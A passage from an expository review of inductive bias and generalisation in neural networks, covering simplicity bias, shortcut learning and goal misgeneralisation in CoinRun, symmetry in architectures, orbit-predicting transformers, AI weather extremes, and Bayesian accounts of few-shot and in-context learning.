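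In *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) listed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They then computed four bounds for neural networks on two tasks, one with images of digits and one with X-rays. All four were vacuous, even under conditions chosen to be favourable, where the correct label for each image stayed the same and every image that could occur in use could also occur in training.

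Breitholtz and Johansson made some generalisation bounds informative by improving the prior, a distribution over the network's weights. These bounds grow with the distance between the prior and the weights after training, which is large when the prior is chosen without data. The researchers therefore trained the network briefly on part of the data, centred the prior on the resulting weights and evaluated the bound on the remaining data. This better-informed inductive bias tightened the guarantee, but only where the training and target distributions overlapped.

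Zhao describes a more cautious recent approach called testable learning. The learner sees labelled training data and unlabelled new data, and must either return a rule with low error or reject the new data.

### Do neural networks prefer simple rules?

The sparsity theorem covers learners that choose sparse rules, but ordinary neural networks are not explicitly required to do so. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a preference for simple rules that exists before any training. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible rules (about 3 × 10^38), and the network could represent almost all of them. They set its weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded which rule it computed each time.

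Some rules came up again and again in ten billion draws. If all the rules were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The researchers estimated that the probabilities of different rules spanned 39 orders of magnitude. The most frequent rules were all simple, as measured by a method based on file compression that gives low scores to repetitive patterns. After training, such networks made more errors on new inputs when the true rule was more complex.

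This left open whether the preference for simplicity caused the good generalisation or merely accompanied it. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used a type of network in which a wider spread of random starting weights makes simple rules less dominant. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the rules that fit did no better than chance, as expected from the counting argument. Networks with the strong preference generalised well when the true rule was simple, and those with the weaker preference did much worse. When the true rule was very complex, both did badly.

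Modestly weakening the preference for simple rules matters so much because complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones. The number of rules of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each rule falls roughly as 2^(−K), so the two effects cancel and the network is about as likely to produce a simple rule as a complex one. In the weakly biased network, each of the simplest rules is still about 10^25 times as likely as the average rule, but there are so many complex rules that the network usually produces one of those. Mingard and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy on two standard image collections when they weakened the preference.

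This is strong evidence that a simplicity bias helps networks generalise within one distribution. However, neither study tested a distribution shift, and a simple rule is not necessarily sparse. For example, "an odd number of the seven inputs are on" is a short description of a rule that uses every input.

### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A network that prefers simple rules will also prefer a simple spurious feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets to test how strong this preference is. In one, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one always appeared with a truck, so either half was enough to determine the label. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the pictures and left the other unchanged. Shuffling the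 digits reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, which showed that the network had relied on the digits and ignored the vehicles.

In a synthetic dataset, the best rule based on a simple feature was right 95 per cent of the time, while several more complex features predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple feature, so their bias towards simplicity reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did not solve the problem.

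In shortcut learning, the subject of a 2020 article by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, a model learns a rule that works on its training data but fails when conditions change. A common example is a classifier that tells water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. It does well on photos of water birds on water but misclassifies a duck on a lawn.

Shortcuts also affect reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns to act from rewards instead of labels. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, avoids enemies and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to random places, agents trained on the standard game often missed it and carried on to the end of the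 level. They could still dodge obstacles but were pursuing the wrong goal.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5 per cent. The coin is often on the way, and when it wasn't, the trained agent went straight past it.

The training data were confounded, because reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward in every level. More levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last 20 per cent of each training level. This variation was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in a level.

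### When networks give up a shortcut

Recent work tries to predict when a network will use the spurious feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the cheapest description of the labels. With N training examples, the cost of a rule in bits is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (bits per label to correct its predictions).

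The rule's description has a fixed length, while the number of bits needed to encode the labels grows with the data. A simple but unreliable rule therefore gives the shortest total when data are scarce, and a complex but accurate rule gives a shorter one when there are enough data. For example, a background rule might take 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label, while a rule about the bird itself takes 2,100 bits and 0.1 bits per label. The bird rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits on each example, so its total is shorter after 5,000 examples.

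Marty and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above five. They gave each digit a colour that was easy to use but unreliable. They also added a watermark, a faint pattern of dots along one edge, which predicted the label well but only for a learner that had memorised many different patterns. They estimated how hard each feature was to use and predicted the number of examples at which networks would switch between features. The correlation between the predicted switching points and those observed in trained networks was 0.976.

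As the data grew, networks switched from relying on colour, a shortcut, to relying on the digit's shape. In the watermark experiments, however, more data eventually made them switch from shape to the watermark, which would fail in a new environment. A network can therefore rely on the right feature at a middle range of dataset sizes, then stop doing so as more data is collected from the same environments. The Texas results show a similar pattern, with a weaker penalty in place of more data.

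The formula also explains why 100,000 levels of CoinRun did not help. If a shortcut predicts every label perfectly, the better rule has no advantage on any example, so no amount of data can offset its extra complexity. Placing the coin slightly differently in each level gives the better rule an advantage. Marty and colleagues note that the switch happens sooner when training environments are more varied, and suggest that pretraining may have the same effect by making complex features easier to learn.

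Their theory assumes that each rule uses separate features and that the switch between rules is sudden. Real networks often mix features and switch gradually, and the experiments used artificial cues. How hard a feature is to learn also depends on the learner. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares two methods for adjusting a network's weights: stochastic gradient descent, the traditional one, and Muon, a newer one that learns different features at a more even pace. The researchers added a spurious pixel to pictures of digits and varied its brightness. When the pixel was faint, stochastic gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the dominant feature, the digit. When the pixel was bright, stochastic gradient descent concentrated on the pixel instead, and Muon did better because it also learned the digit.

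## Assumptions built into architecture and training

A network's preference for simple features is a by-product of how engineers build and train it, but they can also add assumptions on purpose. A survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), *Informed Machine Learning*, identifies four places where prior knowledge can enter. Suppose an engineer is training a program to predict the paths of planets, and she knows that a lone planet circling a star neither gains nor loses energy. She could use this knowledge in:

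- the training data, by adding simulated orbits that obey the law to the observed ones;
- the set of allowed rules, by choosing an architecture that can only represent motion with constant energy;
- the learning algorithm, by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the energy of a predicted orbit changes;
- the final choice of rule, by testing the trained program and rejecting it if its planets gain energy.

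Restricting the set of rules a model can learn is the strictest option because it is an absolute bias, which no amount of data can override, whereas strong evidence can outweigh a penalty. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (Mialon, 2022) restricts the rules so that a network can learn from small datasets. It replaces some of the network's learned weights with known mathematical functions that reflect the structure of sentences, proteins or molecules.

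### How convolution saves examples

The best-known restriction of this kind is convolution, used in networks that process images. In an ordinary layer, every output has its own weight for every pixel. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and an output of the same size, that makes 1,024 × 1,024 weights, or about a million. A convolutional layer instead slides one small filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position. A 3 by 3 filter has only nine weights, and a filter that learns to detect the tip of a cat's ear in one corner of the picture can also detect it anywhere else.

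If a cat in a picture moves ten pixels to the right, a convolutional filter's response to it also moves ten pixels to the right. This property is called translation equivariance. A later step can discard the position, for example by keeping only the largest response from anywhere in the picture. The result is then translation invariant, meaning it stays the same wherever the cat is. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* that different tasks need different properties. A program that draws a box around the cat needs equivariance, while one that only names the animal needs invariance.

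Such a symmetry can reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. Suppose seven lamps stand in a ring, each on or off, and a rule labels every pattern "yes" or "no". There are 128 patterns and therefore 2^128 possible rules, and by the counting argument a learner with no bias must see all 128 patterns to know the whole rule. If the learner can assume that turning the ring never changes the label, it can group together patterns that are turns of one another. "All on" and "all off" each form a group of their own, and the other 126 patterns form 18 groups of seven. That leaves 20 groups and 2^20 possible rules, or about a million, so 20 labelled patterns, one from each group, are enough to determine the whole rule.

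Restricting the learner to symmetric rules also helps it generalise under some distribution shifts. If the training data contain only one pattern from each group, the learner still labels the rotated versions correctly, even though they had zero probability in training. This works only if rotating a pattern never changes its label. If the label depends on whether the top lamp is on, a learner restricted to symmetric rules can never represent the correct rule.

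The opposite edges of real images do not join up, and practical networks only approximate translation symmetry. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that convolutional networks can fail even after modest changes in an image's position or size.

### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Planetary orbits are a useful test of whether a general-purpose network can do without such help, because physicists already know the right rule. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' masses and r is the distance between them. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but Newton's also applies to many other problems.

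Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a solar system with one star and up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, so the network predicted a planet's next position in the same way that a language model predicts the next word. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.)

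To find out whether the network had picked up Newton's mechanics along the way, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". They reasoned from the no-free-lunch theorems that the way a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its bias. The probe has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate description of the world. Here it was the Newtonian state of a solar system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
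2. Invent many small tasks in which the answer depends only on that state. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset and record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Check whether orbits with similar states receive similar predictions across the copies, and orbits with different states receive different ones. As a standard of comparison, use an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

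The network did poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. After training on the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems. To find the law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not involve distance. The search found a different formula for each of the five samples, and none was close to Newton's. The same search applied to the oracle's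 predictions recovered the correct law every time.

Experiments with the board game Othello help explain how a network can predict well but represent the underlying rule so poorly. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often put pieces on the wrong squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The initial training had rewarded only move prediction, which did not require the full board.

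Architecture also made a difference in a simpler task, where the networks had to track a walker on a line with five positions. One score measured whether a network treated two routes that ended at the same position alike, with 1 being perfect. A transformer scored 0.48, and an LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from step to step, scored 0.78.

The probe can only compare a network with a description the researcher has thought of, so a low score does not show what the network relies on instead. The orbit network was also small by current standards and was trained only on orbits. But it was trained on 20 billion tokens of noise-free data, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain its failure.

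### Three assumptions that bring out the force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure to missing inductive biases and added three.

The first assumption was spatial smoothness. Neighbouring bins represent almost the same position, but a network that treats them as tokens starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each and must learn from data that they are close. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear read-out of a bin's position from its list of numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to compute when positions are represented inaccurately. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

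This let small errors build up, because the network predicts a whole orbit by using each predicted position as an input for the next prediction. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. To build in the second assumption, stability, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set. Vafa and colleagues had found that bins gave better predictions, and Liu and colleagues got a similar result with large training sets when they left out the noise.

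The third assumption was that only the recent past matters. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

where the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position relative to the star. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, provided that the network works out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that can look back over 100 positions has another option: it can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues varied this window and measured how accurately they could read different quantities from the network's internal activity.

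| Positions in the window | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The short window thus favours Newton's solution, while the long window favours Kepler's. The network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. An engineer who chose between the networks by prediction error would therefore pick the one that represents the force less well.

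Liu and colleagues speculate that a network which has found the mechanism could cope with situations radically unlike its training data. However, as Vafa and colleagues point out, being able to read a quantity from a network's activity does not prove that the network uses it. This kind of evidence is weaker than their test of how a network behaves on a new task. The simulated planets also all circled a star of the same mass, at distances between about 0.1 and 3.6 units, so the data contain no information on how the force changes with the star's mass or how strong it is at a distance of 50 units.

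Liu and colleagues also drew on physics when choosing the window. They call their assumptions minimal, and these are much weaker than writing Newton's law into the network. But the researchers tried a window of two because they already knew that the law needs only two positions. Someone studying an unknown system would have to try several windows, and could not use prediction error to choose between them.

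### Where a correct symmetry stops helping

Rocha and colleagues tested extrapolation on the curve 1/r², which has the same form as Newton's law of gravity, with r as a point's distance from the centre. They compared generic networks with networks that had rotational symmetry built in. The symmetric networks computed r exactly, then fitted a curve to it, so rotating a point around the centre could not change their answer.

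At angles absent from the training data, the symmetric networks' error barely changed, going from 0.049 to 0.046. At distances absent from the training data, their error was 4.88, about twice the generic networks' 2.42. Their assumption of symmetry was correct, but it did not help them generalise to new distances.

This is because the symmetry implies that all points at the same distance have the same value, so a new angle is not really a new case. But it doesn't determine how the value changes with distance, which the network has to learn by fitting a curve. The most common kind of network builds its curves from straight pieces and extends the last piece beyond the data. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a network trained on x² between −3 and 3. Its slope at the edge is about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts roughly 27 instead of 36, and the gap keeps growing as x increases. The same kind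 of network extrapolates |x| almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight lines.

They conclude from this that one can predict where a model will fail by tracing how it computes each quantity and looking for fitted components. For example, some networks for physical systems conserve energy exactly, because their designers built that in, but can still put a planet in the wrong place because the rest of the calculation is fitted. Comparing the predictions of several networks is a poor substitute for this check. At the new distances, the generic networks' predictions differed from one another by only 9 per cent as much as they differed from the correct values, because all the networks had extended their curves in similar straight lines.

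Rocha and colleagues also make the much broader claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. A single small experiment cannot establish this. They also require generalisation to be exact, although a small error is acceptable for many purposes.

Schott and colleagues studied how much built-in assumptions help with images. They used four image collections in which a few factors, such as an object's size, colour and position, determine the whole picture. A network might train on small and medium-sized hearts and then have to estimate the size of large ones. They compared 17 approaches, including ordinary convolutional networks, networks with built-in rotational symmetry and networks pretrained on large image collections, and trained more than 2,000 models.

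None of the approaches handled all the shifts, and values beyond the training range were especially difficult. The models' answers were mostly closer to the training average than the true values were, so a large heart, for example, would be predicted to be medium-sized. Different architectures also made similar mistakes. This fits the rotation experiment, because convolution builds in an assumption about position but none about how an object looks when it grows.

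On pictures of simple objects in a room, many models did generalise to new combinations of familiar values and to values between those in their training data. When only one factor was out of range, the models still estimated the others fairly accurately. When Schott and colleagues supplied an ideal representation that already separated the factors, the network trained on top of it generalised with an R² of at least 0.99. The difficulty was learning such a representation from pictures. But these results date from 2021, and the models were far smaller than today's.

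Rocha and colleagues reconcile the drift towards the average with the straight-line errors on x² by explaining that they occur under different conditions. Networks with few inputs and no limit on the size of their outputs tend to continue in a straight line. Many image networks rescale their internal signals, which keeps the output within bounds and pulls it towards a constant for very unfamiliar inputs.

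### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is a practical way to compare built-in knowledge with learning from data. Traditional forecasts solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which still apply in record-breaking weather. AI weather models learn mainly from a few decades of past weather, so they may be less reliable for events more extreme than any in that period.

Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI weather models can predict tropical cyclones stronger than any in their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) lists their paper among the studies that found serious shortcomings and raised the concern that these models succeed only in conditions well represented in training. Unusual paths can also be hard to predict. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports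 that Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, predicted cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better than traditional models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a global study of record heat, cold and wind. Three AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and the errors grew with the size of the new record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural difficulty with extrapolation.

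In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion. The three models each gave a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C. If a researcher looks only at the days on which the record fell, this forecast is two degrees too low every time. The same error would appear whether or not the model could extrapolate.

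A fairer test of a weather model is whether it gives a new record the right probability. Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these systems with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, using weather over land in 2022, which none of the four had trained on. The AI systems forecast heat and cold records better at almost every lead time from two to ten days, including temperatures far beyond the old record. For heat, their advantage grew as the records became more extreme, partly because the physics-based system predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank for more extreme records and at longer lead times.

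Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, reached a similar conclusion about heat in every region they studied, and weather station measurements confirmed it. This confirmation matters because the choice of reference data can affect the result. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the ranking of some single-forecast models reversed when they switched from one reconstruction of past weather to another.

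The results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau and colleagues tested FGN, a Google DeepMind model, on cyclones from 2025. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could compare, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual location than the European physics-based ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, especially early in the forecast.

The training data may be partly responsible for the weak winds. FGN was trained first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and then on sharper data. The storms it predicted were still similar in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this similarity does not prove ERA5 is the cause. If it is, the model reproduced an error in its data rather than failing to extrapolate.

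FGN reproduced a physical relationship that nobody had built in. Cyclones with lower central pressure tend to have stronger winds, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN's forecasts, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. Training scored each variable and location separately, so the score did not directly reward the model for getting the relationship between wind and pressure right.

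These studies weaken the claim that AI models fail as soon as the weather goes beyond past records, but they do not fully answer Sun and colleagues' question. A temperature that breaks the record in one city may be common in another, and a network that uses the same weights across the map can learn from the second city how to forecast for the first. Chalumeau and colleagues selected their storms for reaching hurricane strength, not for being stronger than every storm in the training data. A cyclone stronger than any recorded anywhere would be a harder test.

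### The argument from scale

The success of the weather models supports a more general case against built-in knowledge. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which benefit from more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, accept that results since then, especially from large language models, have mostly supported Sutton.

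Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention to relate them, have far fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. They tend to do worse when training images are scarce, but can match or beat convolutional networks when there are enough. Many networks for molecules have a built-in assumption that rotating a molecule doesn't change it. AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules very well without an architecture that enforces this symmetry.

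A symmetry can become less useful as a learner sees more data. In the ring of lamps, it reduces the number of patterns a learner has to see from 128 to 20, but a learner that has already seen all 128 gains nothing from it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) notes that the specialised operations needed to enforce rotational symmetry are complex and slow, so an engineer with a fixed compute budget may prefer a larger, simpler network.

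*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with and without built-in symmetry on predicting how rigid objects move and collide. The symmetric networks needed fewer examples. The others could match them through data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the examples, such as rotated ones, but needed many more passes through the data. With equal computation, the symmetric networks did better at every level tested.

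*Scaling Laws and Symmetry* studied networks that predict the forces between atoms and concluded that symmetry matters more as networks and datasets grow. In many such experiments, the error follows a power law, falling by a constant factor each time the amount of computation grows tenfold. An assumption that lowers the error by the same proportion at every scale keeps a constant relative advantage, while one that makes the error fall faster becomes more valuable as computation grows.

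Both studies concern physical problems whose exact symmetry the designers knew in advance, where one would expect built-in structure to do best. They show that scale does not always make such structure unnecessary, but not that it would help with language or ordinary photographs, where few exact symmetries are known.

Networks without built-in symmetry can still rely on prior knowledge, which makes their success weaker evidence against it. An engineer who trains a network on rotated copies of a molecule has to know that rotation doesn't change the property being predicted. This puts the assumption in the training data instead of the architecture, so the network can learn it approximately and depart from it if necessary. Convolution, a penalty in the loss and rotated copies all supply the same kind of knowledge, but the bitter lesson applies most clearly to the rigid methods.

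Another objection, from Rozanov and colleagues, is that some data take too long to collect. Programs that learn to play Go or solve mathematical problems can check an answer in less than a second, and typically need a million or more checks. A million checks done one after another would take 114 years if each took an hour, and more than 2,700 years if each took a day, as in some laboratory work.

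Their argument has a simple mathematical form. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in M independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, a million attempts are practically certain to produce a success, but 100 attempts do so only about 10 per cent of the time. If expert knowledge raises p to 0.05, the chance of success in 100 attempts is more than 99 per cent. A search that can make attempts quickly has little need for such knowledge, but a slow one may fail without it.

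Rozanov and colleagues tested this on writing code for graphics processors, where compiling and timing a program can take from 2 to 30 minutes. As human programmers do, they had a language model first get its code to run, then make it correct, and only then make it fast. This did better than leading methods without the separate stages, for models of different sizes. The result supports the larger claim only modestly, because waiting minutes for feedback is very different from waiting weeks. They also supplied their expert knowledge mainly through longer prompts, so much of what they call an inductive bias was in practice context, given to a general-purpose model already trained on a vast amount of data.

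## Learning from few examples with priors taken from earlier tasks

A learner can get some of its assumptions from earlier tasks, so engineers need not supply them all. This matters most when data are sparse, because many rules fit the data and the choice among them depends heavily on the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of drawing the observed examples if the rule is true.

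### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the psychologist Tenenbaum studied learning from few examples with a game. A computer program has a hidden rule about the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few numbers drawn at random from those that satisfy the rule and must judge which other numbers satisfy it.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. Three of the rules that fit are "even numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, "powers of two from 2 to 64", which has 6, and "powers of two except 32", which has 5. If the program draws examples at random from the rule's members, each draw has probability 1/50, 1/6 or 1/5 respectively, and the likelihood of n examples is (1/size)^n. Suppose also that the player initially considers "even" ten times as probable as "powers of two".

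| Examples so far | Likelihood of "even" | Likelihood of "powers of two" | Likelihood of "powers of two except 32" | Odds between "even" and "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10 to 1 for "even" |
| 16 | 1/50 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1.2 to 1 for "even" |
| 16, 8 | 1/2,500 | 1/36 | 1/25 | 6.9 to 1 for "powers of two" |
| 16, 8, 2 | 1/125,000 | 1/216 | 1/125 | 58 to 1 for "powers of two" |
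| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 1/6,250,000 | 1/1,296 | 1/625 | 482 to 1 for "powers of two" |

Each example multiplies the odds in favour of "powers of two" over "even" by 50/6, or about 8.3, so two examples are enough to overturn the player's initial preference for "even". If the rule were "even", it would be a strange coincidence for every example to be a power of two.

By the same arithmetic, the likelihood of "powers of two except 32" is about twice that of "powers of two" after four examples, so a player with no prior preference between them should bet that 32 does not belong. Tenenbaum's eight participants did not do this. They rated nearly every power of two as certain to belong and nearly every other number as certain not to. Only the prior can explain this. If a player starts out considering the plain rule 100 times as probable as the one with the exception, it is still 48 times as probable after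 four examples. The player would need to see 26 examples, none of them 32, before the rule with the exception became more probable.

The preference for small sets also depends on an assumption about how the examples were chosen. If someone had picked numbers from 1 to 100 without regard to the rule, and the program had answered "yes" to these four, all three rules would explain the answers equally well and the odds would stay at 10 to 1 for "even".

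Tenenbaum's full model has 5,083 rules, including every interval of consecutive numbers, and averages their predictions, weighted by each rule's probability. It accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version that ignored how many numbers each rule covers accounted for 74 per cent, and one that ignored the prior and always chose the smallest set that fit the examples accounted for 47 per cent.

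Language models do not necessarily play the game as people do. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. After one example, it rarely accepted any other number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and mathematically related ones. After four, its answers matched the Bayesian model about as closely as people's did. Of the variants of the Bayesian model that were fitted, the one with no prior matched o1-mini best and people worst. The result is about an old model, but it shows that sensible answers from four examples are weak evidence of a human-like prior, since o1-mini differed from people when given only one.

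### Training on many tasks

Tenenbaum wrote the prior by hand, giving half of the probability to mathematical rules and half to intervals. For photographs or sentences, nobody can list the possible rules. Meta-learning gets around this by training a network on many different tasks so that it needs fewer examples for the next one. (The learner must still have some bias to begin with, since the counting argument applies to a series of tasks as well.)

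One form of meta-learning looks for good starting weights. In each round, the procedure picks a task, copies the network, trains the copy on a few examples and measures its errors on other examples of the same task. It then adjusts the original network so that a future copy would make fewer errors after training. In the other form, the weights stay fixed when a new task arrives, and the network has to learn the task in context, from examples included in its input with the question.

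The second form is directly linked to Bayes' rule. A network could be trained on millions of number games in which "even" is the hidden rule ten times as often as "powers of two". Among the games that begin with 16 and 8, "powers of two" would be the rule about seven times as often as "even", as in the table. To minimise its average loss, the network must therefore make the predictions that Bayes' rule gives for prior odds of 10 to 1 in favour of "even". The frequencies of the training tasks act as the prior, although no one has written any probabilities into the network.

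Networks can come close to this in practice. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a transformer that was trained to imitate Tenenbaum's model and usually made very similar predictions.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Large language models train on ordinary documents, which are rarely laid out as tasks with examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that these documents still teach models to learn from examples in a prompt, because each document has a hidden "concept" running through it. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers early that the text is a biography will predict the rest better.

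A prompt can then work by pointing to a concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continued "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". In the notation of Xie and colleagues, slightly simplified,

p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt).

As the prompt grows, the last factor concentrates on the concept that the examples share.

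Prompts differ from the documents a model is trained on. In a biography, the word "German" is usually followed by an occupation and hardly ever by another person's name, but a name can easily come next in a prompt that lists people and their nationalities. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still approach the best possible ones as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than is lost through the unnatural jumps between examples. The proof also assumes that the concept occurred in training and that the model has learned its training distribution exactly.

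A test of the idea used artificial text generated from five concepts, about 10 million tokens in all. Transformers trained on this text learned from examples in the prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the training text contained only one concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens in random order. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, as one would expect of a learner whose prior gives those concepts no weight.

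Whether large language models are Bayesian learners is less certain. One test is that a Bayesian learner cannot expect its predictions to shift in a particular direction. If it gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 now, the average of its possible predictions after the next toss must also be 0.6. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which language models failed this test. The Bayesian account is therefore better treated as an approximation, useful for explaining why the examples in a prompt help and why familiar concepts are easier to evoke.

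### How many training tasks are enough?

If a network's prior contained only its training tasks, it could never learn any other task. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point at which transformers overcome this limit. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. Each example was eight random numbers and a target, the weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each target from the examples before it.

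The researchers drew M lists of weights at random, trained the transformer on those tasks only and then tested it on new lists. Two ideal methods served as comparisons:

- The narrow method considers only the M training tasks. It averages their weights, giving each task a share proportional to exp(−S/(2σ²)), where S is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian method if the training tasks are the prior.
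- The broad method, known as ridge regression, allows any list of weights and treats small weights as more probable than large ones. This is the Bayesian method for the whole distribution from which the researchers drew their tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow method, excellent on the tasks it had trained on and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards the broad method. More training examples per task made it specialise further in its training tasks when the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768, but brought it closer to the broad method above that threshold. There, it solved new tasks almost as well as any method could.

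This contradicts the simple account in which the training tasks are the prior. The narrow method has the lowest possible loss in training, yet a network trained on enough tasks learned a different method that worked better on new ones. Some bias in the architecture or the training procedure must have led it to generalise beyond the training tasks. One known influence is weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which reduced the number of training tasks needed.

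The number of tasks needed roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the lists, from about 2^14 tasks for eight weights to about 2^16 for 32, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Collecting more data without more variety made networks below the threshold worse at new tasks. All of the new tasks were still weighted sums with weights from the same distribution, so the experiment shows how a network generalises within a family of tasks but does not test whether it generalises to a new family.

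### Priors for instructions, languages and tables

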